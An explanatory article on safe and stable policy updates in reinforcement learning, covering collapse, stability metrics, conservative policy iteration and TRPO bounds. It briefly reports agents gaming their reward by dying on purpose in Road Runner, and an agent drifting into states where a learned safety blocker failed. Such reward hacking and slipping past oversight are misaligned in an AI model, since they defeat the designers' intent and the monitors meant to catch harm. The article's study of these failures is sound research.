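# Safe and stable policy updates in reinforcement learning, and what they cost in data and exploration

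## What a policy update is and how a bad one does harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each attempt, the agent receives a number that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to shape the answers of large language models. Training is a long series of changes to the agent's behaviour, and any one of them may make the agent worse, sometimes badly and permanently. Since at least 2002, researchers have looked for ways to bound, test or restrain these changes. The restraints have drawbacks, usually that the agent needs more experience or never tries some possibilities.

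### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent picks its actions using a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. When the policy is a neural network, these probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers, called the parameters θ.

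The return is the sum of the rewards, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, defines the agent's goal as maximising it. Many algorithms discount the sum by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agent uses two further quantities to decide which actions to favour. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking that action, minus the value of the state. If a state has a value of 10 and the expected return after turning left there is 12, turning left has an advantage of 2.

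Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, lays out the basic training procedure, the policy gradient method. The agent runs its current policy and records a batch of experience. It estimates the advantage of every action in the batch. It then computes an average over the batch,

ĝ = average of Σ ∇log π(a|s) · Â(s,a),

where Â is the estimated advantage and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a likelier in state s. Actions with a positive advantage push the parameters towards themselves and actions with a negative one push them away. Finally the agent takes a step, θ_new = θ_old + α·ĝ, with α the step size or learning rate. That step is the policy update. The agent throws the batch away, collects another with the new policy, and repeats.

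### How far a step moves the policy

The step size α fixes how far the parameters move for a given ĝ. What matters to anyone affected by the agent is how far its behaviour moves, and for that researchers compare the action probabilities before and after. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

which is zero when the distributions P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ. Total variation is easier to picture: ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, the share of probability that has moved from some actions to others. Entropy, −Σ P(a) log P(a), describes a single distribution. It is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly and near zero when the policy almost always does the same thing.

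Fragkiadaki (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradients*, and later Brunskill use a simple policy to show why the change in parameters is a poor guide to the change in the policy. The agent has two actions and one parameter x, and it picks action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The table shows the effect of increasing x by 2 from two starting points.

| x | p | KL(old‖new) | Total variation | Entropy |
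|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.69 → 0.37 |
| 5 → 7 | 0.993 → 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.040 → 0.007 |

Measured by KL divergence, the step from 0 changes the policy more than fifty times as much as the step from 5. (In the other direction, KL(new‖old), the larger figure is 0.33.) A real network has thousands or millions of parameters and a different distribution in every state, so an engineer cannot tell from α what a step will do to the policy. If α is too small, progress is unacceptably slow, and Brunskill adds that the right value changes as θ changes.

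### Why a bad update feeds on itself

Badly chosen steps also harm supervised learning, but there the network keeps learning from the same fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the updated policy determines what data the agent collects next. In Fragkiadaki's account, a step goes too far and makes the policy bad, the agent collects its next batch under that policy, and performance collapses without recovery.

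Suppose that in the two-action policy, action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives 0, and a faulty estimate of the advantages has pushed x down to −5. The agent now picks action 1 about once in 149 tries. Roughly half of all batches of 100 tries will not contain it, and the agent learns nothing from those batches because every action in them had the same reward. Even a perfect estimate of the gradient would correct the policy only slowly, because the gradient's size is p(1 − p), which has shrunk from 0.25 at x = 0 to less than 0.007. A supervised learner in the same position, with examples that all show action 1 as the right answer, would have a gradient of 1 − p, or 0.993, which is close to the largest possible. The supervised learner's correction grows with its error, while the reinforcement learner now rarely produces the data it needs to correct its own.

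Recovery can also be harder with large networks because they can lose much of their ability to learn. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks using proximal policy optimization, a popular method designed to limit how much each update changes the policy. They varied how many passes the agent made over each batch of data. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks despite the limit on updates. Moalla and colleagues call the collapse irrecoverable because the policy networks had by then also lost much of their capacity to fit new targets, so the agent could not have used good data even if it had found any.

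### When instability becomes a safety problem

A collapse in a simulator wastes computing time, but it matters more when the agent acts on people or machinery. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return in problems where it is also important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning matters because an agent can do damage before it reaches a harmless policy.

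The oldest worry is harm during learning. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods ignore risk and can harm the agent or things around it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a robot helicopter that flies into the ground and an industrial control system that causes serious problems. Engineers can often hard-code a defence, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Amodei and colleagues think this works when the possible failures are few and known in advance, but doubt that anyone could list them all for an agent running a power grid. A bad update increases the risk of harm because the agent must follow the damaged policy at least until it has collected another batch of data.

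An update also puts earlier safety tests out of date, because the agent now runs a different policy from the one the engineers tested. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate a human overseer in the Atari game Road Runner and stop any action that would kill the agent on the first level. Deaths were very rare early in training, and the system would have passed any audit then. After 16 million frames, the death rate had climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight, because continued learning had led the agent to a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate twentyfold, to 0.0001 per frame. Amodei and colleagues had listed safe incremental updates, in systems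 that alternate between learning and deployment, as an open research problem. The problem still affects commercial products; in April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it.

An agent's policy determines the data it learns from next, which is a safety concern in itself when the agent collects those data in the real world. After a bad update, each batch records real failures, and the agent needs more such batches to recover. It may never recover, because a badly chosen action can trap it in states it cannot leave, as Amodei and colleagues note.

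Finally, an update can erase safe behaviour that the agent had already learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and pick the highest. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops generating examples of it. As the old examples drop out of the memory from which the network trains, the network forgets what it learned and the agent causes the catastrophe again. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them. A large penalty for the catastrophe does not help, because it disappears from memory with the examples.

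Saunders and colleagues measured such forgetting in the game of Pong, where they had declared one zone of the screen catastrophic. They counted how often a trained agent still attempted to enter it:

- with learning switched on, 0.012 times per episode;
- with learning on and all randomness removed from the choice of action, 0.079 times;
- with the learning rate set to zero, 0.003 times;
- with the learning rate at zero and no randomness, never.

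So the continuing updates explain most of it, and randomness in the policy explains little. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The comparison is clean, but it covers one simple game and a 2016-era algorithm, so the rates themselves do not carry over to other systems.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was to train a separate network on a permanent store of the states that preceded catastrophes. The agent subtracts this network's output from its value estimates as a penalty. They proved that if the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, and the penalty has weight λ, the agent that is optimal under the penalty loses at most λε of average return. The theorem assumes an accurate danger model and an agent that finds the optimum. It guarantees nothing about the individual updates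 before that point, which constrained policy optimization later tried to certify.

### How researchers measure stability

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures that much later work has adopted. It measures dispersion, the width of the spread of results, as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It avoids the standard deviation because training results often cluster in two groups, the runs that improved substantially and the runs that stayed near their starting performance. It measures risk, or how bad the worst results are, with conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of cases. With 200 results and α = 0.05, this is the mean of the worst ten.

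Applied to a training run, these give several distinct numbers:

- Dispersion across runs compares repeated runs of the same algorithm that differ, for instance, only in the random seed. A wide spread means that a good result may have been luck.
- Dispersion across time measures jitter within one run, after removing the upward trend that everybody wants.
- Short-term risk averages the worst drops from one evaluation to the next.
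- Long-term risk averages the worst drawdowns, a drawdown being the gap between current performance and the best so far. An agent that loses 2 points at each of twenty evaluations shows no alarming single drop and a drawdown of 40.

*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses the drawdown measure because an algorithm that does well on it is less likely to forget behaviour it has learned, a problem that also concerned Lipton and colleagues. More recently, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the measures of dispersion across time and across runs to agents that defend computer networks.

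Chan and colleagues tried the measures on five algorithms for simulated robot control, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. When Chan and colleagues froze the final policies and ran each one repeatedly, both algorithms were relatively unreliable. On Atari games, Rainbow had the better median performance but was less reliable than another algorithm on many of the measures. Average scores alone would not show these differences in reliability.

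An agent that learns nothing never falls from its peak, so Chan and colleagues divide drawdown by the range of performance each algorithm achieves. Measured drawdown also depends on how often the experimenter evaluates the agent, because a collapse between two evaluations can go unseen.

### What caution costs

Making every update small limits the harm a bad one can do, but it reduces sample efficiency, so the agent needs more experience to reach a given performance. Plain policy gradient methods already have poor sample efficiency because they are on-policy, meaning that the gradient formula holds only for data from the current policy. Each batch therefore serves for one step, and smaller steps require more batches. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the documentation of one method that limits the KL divergence of each update, suggests limits such as 0.01. Under that limit, the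 two-action policy needs about six updates to go from 0.50 to 0.88, where the unrestrained step took one. At the documentation's default of 4,000 interactions per batch, that is about 24,000 interactions instead of 4,000. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) describes the extreme case, conservative policy iteration, as needing an enormous number of samples to guarantee steady improvement.

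Learning off-policy, from data that an older or different policy produced, would let the learner get more from each batch, but Brunskill describes it as less stable than learning on-policy. Stability can also save data, because a collapse wastes all the experience that went into the lost policy. OpenAI argues for limiting KL divergence partly on grounds of efficiency, since engineers who fear a collapse must otherwise keep every parameter step small, including the many that would have been harmless.

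Exploration, which means trying actions of uncertain value to learn about them, is hard to reconcile with staying close to the current policy. An agent that stays close rarely tries actions its policy neglects. If a much better policy is very different from the current one, the agent may need many updates to find it, or may never find it. Amodei and colleagues still recommend this restriction for safety. They suggest starting from human demonstrations and limiting how far the agent explores away from them, though the agent may then miss whatever the demonstrators did not know.

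A limit on each update does not protect exploration either. The step from x = 5 to x = 7 has a KL divergence of 0.008, so it would pass a limit of 0.01, yet it cuts the agent's use of action 2 from once in 149 tries to once in about 1,100. A series of such steps can stop the agent from trying an action altogether. OpenAI warns that policies typically become less random over training, because the update rule favours rewards already found, and may get stuck on a mediocre solution. Entropy is the usual measure of this randomness, but it is imperfect. In the collapsed agents that Moalla and colleagues studied, entropy was high because the network chose actions almost uniformly at random, whatever the state.

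### Stable training and safe behaviour

All the stability measures above are calculated from the return, so they show whether the agent keeps earning reward but not whether the behavior that earns it is safe. In Road Runner, for example, agents tend to learn to kill themselves on purpose at a precise moment, because dying then sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where they score more than they would on the second. An agent that has learned this earns more reward than before and can keep earning it reliably, so its updates count as successful by all of these measures.

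Expected return can hide bad outcomes even when the reward measures the right things, because it is an average. García and Fernández reproduce a small example in which one policy has an expected return of about 311 and another about 310. In the worst case, the first yields about 44 and the second still yields 310. Updates that improve expected return at every step will lead to the first policy, despite its much lower worst-case return.

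Conversely, an erratic training run in a simulator may harm nobody if the engineers choose and test the final policy carefully.

Berducci and Grosu observe that the literature uses "safe" in several senses. It can describe the finished policy, which respects certain limits, or the whole training process, which respects them throughout. They themselves apply it to the algorithm: a safe algorithm is one that, with high probability, will not return a policy whose performance is below a set threshold. This last sense comes close to stability, and whether it protects anyone depends on what "performance" includes. To bring harm in explicitly, researchers give the agent a cost signal separate from the reward and require

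expected total cost ≤ d,

with d a threshold that the designer sets, while the agent maximises return as before. The cost can be as simple as 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation, and for a self-driving car Berducci and Grosu put the number of requirements to consider at more than 200.

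## Conservative policy iteration

Policy iteration is one of the oldest ways of improving a policy. The algorithm computes the value of every action in every state under the current policy, switches to the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action everywhere, and repeats. With exact values, no switch makes the policy worse. Large problems have too many states for exact values, so programs estimate them, and a switch can then do harm. If the estimated state values are wrong by at most ε, the greedy policy may be worse than the old one by as much as

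2γε / (1 − γ).

If the estimate of the current policy's value is off by at most ε in any state, switching to the greedy policy can lower the value by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, this is 18 times the error, so if policy values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 allows a fall of 0.9. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed conservative policy iteration to prevent such falls. The algorithm moves only a small part of the way towards the greedy policy at each update.

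Kakade and Langford ask three questions about any update method. Does some measure of performance improve at every step? How hard is it to check that a particular update improves this measure? What performance does the agent reach after a reasonable number of updates? Greedy updates based on approximate values do poorly on all three. Policy gradient methods do well on the first, since a small enough step along the true gradient raises the expected return, but Kakade and Langford show that finding the gradient's direction can take an infeasible amount of data.

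### The performance difference identity

The method uses an exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies. Kakade and Langford multiply returns by 1 − γ so that values lie between 0 and R, the largest possible one-step reward. The calculations below use the same scale.

Let V and A be the values and advantages of the old policy, and let the agent follow the new policy from a state s₀. The advantage of the action it takes at step t is the expected value of

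(1 − γ)r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Multiply this by γ^t and add up all the steps. The reward terms sum to the new policy's value. The V terms cancel in pairs, because +γV(s₁) from step 0 meets −γV(s₁) from step 1, and so on down the line, until only −V(s₀) is left. The sum is therefore the new value minus the old one. Averaged over starting states, this gives

η(new) − η(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_old(s,a) ], with s and a drawn from the new policy's behaviour,

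where η is a policy's expected value from the start. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …

In words, the new policy is better by exactly the advantages, measured under the old policy, that it collects along its own path. This average is over states that the new policy visits, but the agent's data come from states that the old policy visits. The agent can instead estimate the policy advantage, written Ā here, which averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the old policy's states. A new policy can have a high Ā and still lead the agent into unfamiliar states where its choices are bad.

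### Mixing the old policy with the new

Conservative policy iteration keeps the two sets of states similar by mixing the policies:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)·π_old(a|s) + α·π′(a|s).

Here π′ is the greedy policy, or an approximation to it. At every step the agent follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Kakade and Langford proved that

η(new) − η(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · ( Ā − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ),

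where M is the largest expected advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α².

The penalty contains the square of α because the estimate can be wrong only if the agent takes an action from π′ now, which has probability α, and has already taken at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)^t by step t, or roughly αt. Until the agent first takes an action from π′, its states come from the old distribution, for which Ā is accurate. Halving α halves the predicted gain but cuts the possible error to about a quarter. Whenever Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, even if π′ is poor in some states. At α = 1 the penalty is 2γM/(1 − γ), which has the same form as the loss from a greedy switch.

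Kakade and Langford mention a two-state problem in which the bound is exact for every α, so a better guarantee needs more information about the two policies. Trust region policy optimization later extended the argument from mixtures to general policies.

### What a guaranteed step costs

The agent does not know M, so the algorithm uses its largest possible value, R. The bound then simplifies to αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2Rα²/(1 − γ)². This is largest at α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4R), where the guaranteed gain is Ā²/(8R).

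With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the bound is α − 200α². It is largest at α = 0.0025, where the agent follows the improved policy π′ on one step in 400 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The actual gain is not much larger, since the predicted improvement at this α is only 0.0025. Above α = 0.005, the bound no longer rules out a loss. If every later π′ also had a policy advantage of 0.1, raising performance from 0 to 1 would take 800 updates at the guaranteed gain. In practice, the advantage shrinks as the policy approaches the best one, and the guaranteed gain shrinks with the square of the advantage, falling to 0.0000125 when the advantage is 0.01.

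The full algorithm works as follows.

1. A separate routine proposes a policy π′ whose policy advantage is within τ of the largest available.
2. The agent estimates that advantage from fresh experience, to within τ/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2τ/3, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it mixes in π′, with α calculated from the estimate minus τ/3, and starts again.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves performance, the algorithm stops within 72R²/τ² proposals, and no policy then has a policy advantage of 2τ or more over the final one. The limit does not depend on the number of states, which was a notable result for 2002, but it is still large. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, it is 7,200 proposals. For two actions and δ = 0.05, Kakade and Langford's sample-size inequality requires about 360,000 simulated runs per proposal, or about 2.6 billion runs in the worst case.

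### Exploration from outside

An agent that never gets worse may still fail to improve much. Kakade and Langford give two examples in which policy gradient methods stall because they explore too little.

In one, 50 states form a chain with a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. A policy that picks actions at random needs 3(2⁵⁰ − 51) steps on average (on the order of 10¹⁵) to cross the chain. Until it reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. That is close to the gradient's true size, but it gives no direction in which to change the policy. Data from another policy that reaches the goal would not help much, because correcting for the difference between the policies would require exponentially large weights on those data.

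The other example has only two states, i and j. The agent begins by spending 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less, and so learns more slowly what to do there. The share of time in j falls to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. Kakade and Langford calculated this for an infinitesimally small learning rate, so smaller updates cannot solve the problem. It arises because the gradient weights each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits it.

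Conservative policy iteration addresses this with a restart distribution, μ. It assumes that the experimenter can start the agent in states drawn from a chosen distribution, for instance one that covers all states evenly. In the chain, one start in 50 would then be right beside the goal. This assumption is weaker than knowing how the environment works, but much stronger than having to continue from wherever the last action led. It usually holds in a simulator, but it does not hold for a power grid.

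The restart distribution μ also changes the theorem's guarantee, which is that each update raises the average return from starts drawn from μ. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, it is not possible for every update to also improve the return from the agent's real starting states. An agent that learns while in service could therefore get worse at its actual job even as the average return from μ rises. They suggest including some real starts in μ but don't prove that this is enough.

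The choice of μ affects the final policy too. If no policy has a policy advantage above τ′ when the algorithm stops, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

τ′/(1 − γ)² · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s),

where d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in state s. With 50 states and an even μ, the ratio is at most 50. At γ = 0.9 and τ′ = 2τ, the shortfall could be 10,000τ, so a guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the best requires τ = 0.00001 and allows up to 720 billion proposals. Kakade and Langford recommend using prior knowledge to concentrate μ on states that a good policy visits. That lowers the ratio, but for a new task the knowledge may not exist.

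Later theory confirms how important the restart distribution μ is. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, constructed problems in which a good restart distribution exists but the learner does not have it. The learner may try any action in any state, yet the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of an episode. They interpret this as proof of the folklore that methods which search only over policies cannot explore by themselves.

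They also show that a good μ is not sufficient. Conservative policy iteration also needs a complete set of candidate policies, meaning that the set contains the greedy improvement on every policy in it. Without completeness, the method can fail badly even when the set contains the best policy, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues show a closely related algorithm failing on a problem only two steps long. This is consistent with the 2002 theorem because, if the set lacks the greedy improvement, the routine that proposes π′ has a large τ and the theorem guarantees very little.

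An agent can build its own substitute for μ if the problem has enough structure. *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) starts the agent from states reached by a mixture of all its earlier policies, and adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent knows little about. An earlier method of this kind, PC-PG, needed on the order of 1/ε¹¹ samples to come within ε of the best policy, so halving the error multiplied the data by about 2,000. The newer algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³, so halving the error multiplies the data by eight. Part of the reduction comes from making small updates, which keep successive policies so similar that one batch of data can serve for many updates. The guarantee holds for problems that are at least approximately linear in a known set of features, and the best methods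 based on value estimates still need less data, about 1/ε².

### Taking longer steps

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares conservative policy iteration with ordinary approximate policy iteration, which switches to the greedy policy every time. The conservative method's guarantee on the final policy can be arbitrarily better, because it depends on how well the restart distribution covers the states that the best policy visits, while the guarantee for greedy switching depends on covering the states that any sequence of policies might reach. But conservative policy iteration may need a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², where ε is now the error of the greedy step, compared with log(1/ε) for greedy switching. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, Scherrer's formulas give about 9,000 and 46 iterations, leaving out constant factors. Conservative policy iteration also has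 to store every policy it has mixed in, so its memory use grows with each iteration.

On a trial problem with 100 states, the original algorithm took several million iterations to stop. Scherrer left it out of the main experiments and tested two faster variants on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states. One used a fixed α of 0.1. The other, which usually converged in fewer than ten iterations, started with the guaranteed α and repeatedly tried doubling it. Both reached about the same average performance and did better than greedy switching, which gave the most variable results and tended to be the worst on average. The differences faded in problems where chance largely determined the next state.

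The mixture was therefore useful at step sizes well above the one the theorem certifies. The fixed α of 0.1 is 40 times the certified value in the worked example, and it comes with no guarantee about any single update. Doubling α until performance stops rising is safer, but it requires evaluating each candidate, which takes few resources in a small simulated problem and many on a real machine.

Scherrer's best results came from another algorithm, policy search by dynamic programming. It takes the first action from its newest policy, the second action from the one before, and so on. Its guarantee is almost as good as that of conservative policy iteration, and it needs about as few iterations as greedy switching. Its results also varied less than those of either variant. It still has to store all its policies.

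Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, took a different route to longer steps: they kept the guarantee for each update and tightened the bound. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *Safe Policy Iteration*, tightened it further. Conservative policy iteration assumes that π′ differs completely from the old policy and that its advantages are spread as widely as possible. The newer bound uses the actual figures:

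α = (1 − γ)Ā / (γ·D·S), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

D is the absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the states the old policy visits. S is the gap between the highest and lowest expected advantage of π′ across states.

Suppose, with γ = 0.9 and Ā = 0.1 as before, that π′ always takes a new action in a quarter of the visited states, gains 0.4 each time, and otherwise matches the current policy. Then D = 0.5 and S = 0.4. The bound becomes α − 9α² instead of α − 200α², so the best α rises from 0.0025 to 0.056 and the guaranteed gain rises from 0.00125 to 0.028, about 22 times as much. The greedy policy may no longer be the best target, because a policy with a slightly smaller average advantage that is closer to the current one can have a better bound. Metelli and colleagues also give each state its own α, which is zero wherever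 π′ does not improve on the current policy.

Much of this gain depends on exact knowledge. S is a difference between extremes, which take many samples to estimate accurately, so for sampled data Metelli and colleagues use a looser bound based on the largest policy change in any state instead of the average. In the example, the policy changes completely in at least one state, so even with a perfect estimate of Ā the step shrinks to about 0.0028, almost as small as Kakade and Langford's. Using a separate step for each state can recover some of the loss.

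"Safe" in the title means only that the expected return does not fall. Metelli and colleagues tested their algorithms on small chains, a prison-escape puzzle and simplified blackjack, none of which involves a separate measure of harm.

### When the values are approximate

The guarantees of Safe Policy Iteration depend on accurate values for nearly every state and action. Neural networks and other function approximators do not provide them, because they represent many states with fewer adjustable numbers, so improving the estimate for one state can introduce an error in another. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) restores part of the guarantees by changing how the agent estimates values.

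Reliable policy iteration accepts a value estimate only if it meets two conditions for every state and action, rather than looking for the most accurate estimate. The new estimate must be at least as high as the previous one, and it must be no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Applying the second condition repeatedly shows that the estimate can never exceed the policy's true value. Among the acceptable estimates, the algorithm takes the one farthest from the previous estimate. This gives a lower bound on the policy's performance that never decreases. The true return can still fall from one update to the next, but not below that bound. A conservative version adds the mixture update and chooses α using a new form of the performance difference identity that allows for errors in the estimates.

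Eshwar and colleagues compared the methods on an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and on a 50-state chain with rewards in two places. In the inventory problem, conservative policy iteration and Safe Policy Iteration estimated values very accurately, but reliable policy iteration found better policies on average, and faster. On the chain, conservative policy iteration did poorly because it learned slowly. The new conservative version was competitive on both problems, but its results varied more between runs on the inventory problem. Caution in the value estimates seems to have helped more than caution in the policy update, at least on these two small problems, where the methods had an exact model of the environment.

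For simulated robots, the conditions became penalties during training. The estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, but occasionally exceeded them early on. Over five runs on a walking task, the modified algorithm's final return averaged 320, compared with 200 for the standard version.

Because of the floor, the agent stops improving if the function approximator cannot represent any higher estimate that meets both conditions, even if a much better policy exists. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as a consequence of reliability rather than a limitation, since it prevents harmful updates. But it is a limitation when the agent stops at a poor policy.

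## Trust region policy optimization on simulated robots

Conservative policy iteration guarantees improvement only when the new policy is a mixture, and the agent must store every policy it has mixed in. This doesn't suit neural networks, where an update normally changes the parameters of a single network. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to any new policy, then relaxed it to get a practical algorithm, TRPO, which trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk.

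### A bound for any change of policy

As in conservative policy iteration, the agent predicts the gain from states that the old policy visits. The predicted gain, G, is the sum of the discounted advantages that the new policy's actions would have in those states. Schulman and colleagues proved that

η(new) − η(old) ≥ G − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Returns omit the factor of 1 − γ that Kakade and Langford used. In the mixture bound, α was instead the probability of following the new policy at each step.

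In the proof, the two policies choose their actions using the same random numbers. Suppose the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. Each policy turns left if a shared random number between 0 and 1 is below its own probability, so they disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens with probability 0.1, which is also the total variation between the policies. Such a pairing, called a coupling, exists for any two distributions.

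The rest of the argument follows the one for mixtures. G can be wrong at step t only if the policies disagree at that step and at an earlier one, which happens with probability at most tα². Summing t·γ^t over all steps gives the factor γ/(1 − γ)², and 4ε bounds the error in the advantages.

The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so the bound still holds with the largest KL divergence in any state in place of α². An agent could therefore choose the policy that maximises

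G − C · KL_max, with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)².

The old policy scores zero, so the best choice scores at least zero. The true change in return is at least as large as the score, so the agent's return never falls if it knows the advantages exactly.

### What the penalty amounts to

With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the penalty coefficient C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or 39,600. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01, the limit that Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, therefore has a penalty of 396. The total variation is then at most 0.1, so the new policy's expected advantage in any state is at most 0.2. The discount weights add up to 100, so the predicted gain is at most 20. The theorem therefore allows the return to fall by 376 or more.

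That is much worse than what can actually happen. If the new policy's expected advantage is between −0.2 and 0.2 in every state, the performance difference identity implies that the return cannot fall by more than 20, so the theorem adds no information at this step size.

Tighter bounds reduce the penalty, but it still exceeds the largest possible gain. The standard inequality between the two measures, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, has an extra factor of ½, which lowers the penalty from 396 to 198 and the largest possible gain from 20 to 14. Keeping the exact probability of an earlier disagreement, 1 − (1 − α)^t, instead lowers the penalty from 396 to 36, which is still above 20. The gain can exceed the published penalty only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000025, which is 1/400 of the limit in the experiments.

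The bound is even looser for long tasks, because the penalty grows with the square of the horizon. This matters for language models, which produce one token, or word fragment, at a time, usually without discounting (γ = 1). The original formula then divides by zero, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version that uses the length of the answer instead. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates a classical error bound of 1,677 for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, where the largest possible reward is 1. The paper's own best bound for a comparable case is much smaller, between 4 and 8, but still exceeds the whole range of the reward.

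### From the theorem to an algorithm

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO departs from the theorem in three ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a constraint. The agent maximises the predicted gain among policies whose KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably.
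- It limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the largest one, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical.
- It estimates advantages from samples and makes no allowance for errors in them, although Kakade and Langford had done so.

Replacing the maximum KL divergence with the average weakens the protection. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the policy changes drastically in one state, with a KL divergence of 1, and stays the same in all others. If that state occurs with probability p, the average divergence is p, while the maximum remains 1. A dangerous change can therefore satisfy a limit on the average if the state is rare enough.

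Using the average divergence is partly justified. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses it to derive a limit on how much return a single TRPO update can lose. This limit holds because a small average change in the policy can shift the distribution of visited states only slightly, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also shows. But the limit does not guarantee improvement, and it still depends on the new policy's expected advantage in the worst state.

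### One update, step by step

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, the actions and the discounted rewards that followed.
2. It computes g, the gradient of the predicted gain. At the old parameters, this equals the ordinary policy gradient.
3. It uses the Fisher information matrix, F, to describe how strongly the policy responds to changes in its parameters. For a small change Δ, the average KL divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ.
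4. It solves Fd = g to find d, the direction with the largest predicted gain for a given KL divergence.
5. It multiplies d by √(2δ / dᵀFd), which makes the approximate KL divergence exactly δ.
6. It checks the resulting policy on the recorded batch. If the predicted gain is not positive or the actual KL divergence exceeds δ, it shortens the step and tries again. This is the line search.

The fourth step would be impossible to do directly for a large network. The one Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so F would have more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method finds an approximate solution using only products of F with vectors, which the agent can compute without storing F. Ten rounds were enough, and because they used only a tenth of the data for these products, the extra computation was about the same as for one more gradient.

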